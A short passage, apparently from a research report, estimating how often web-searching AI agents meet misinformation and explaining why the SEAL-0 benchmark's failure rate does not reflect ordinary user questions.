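Exposure also depends on the user and the task. Someone who publishes false pages about a product or event can make exposure far more common for questions on that subject. Long research tasks also increase exposure. If each search had an independent 1.1% chance of returning misinformation, an agent that ran 50 searches per task would encounter some in about 42% of tasks (1 − 0.989⁵⁰), although much of it might be irrelevant to the final answer.

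SEAL-0's scores have the same limitation even though its pages are real. Its questions were all chosen because they brought up bad search results, so a model's 39% failure rate on SEAL-0 is not its failure rate on the questions people normally ask. To measure ordinary error rates, researchers would need a random sample of real users' questions, a record of every page the agent opened, and people to check both the pages and the answers.
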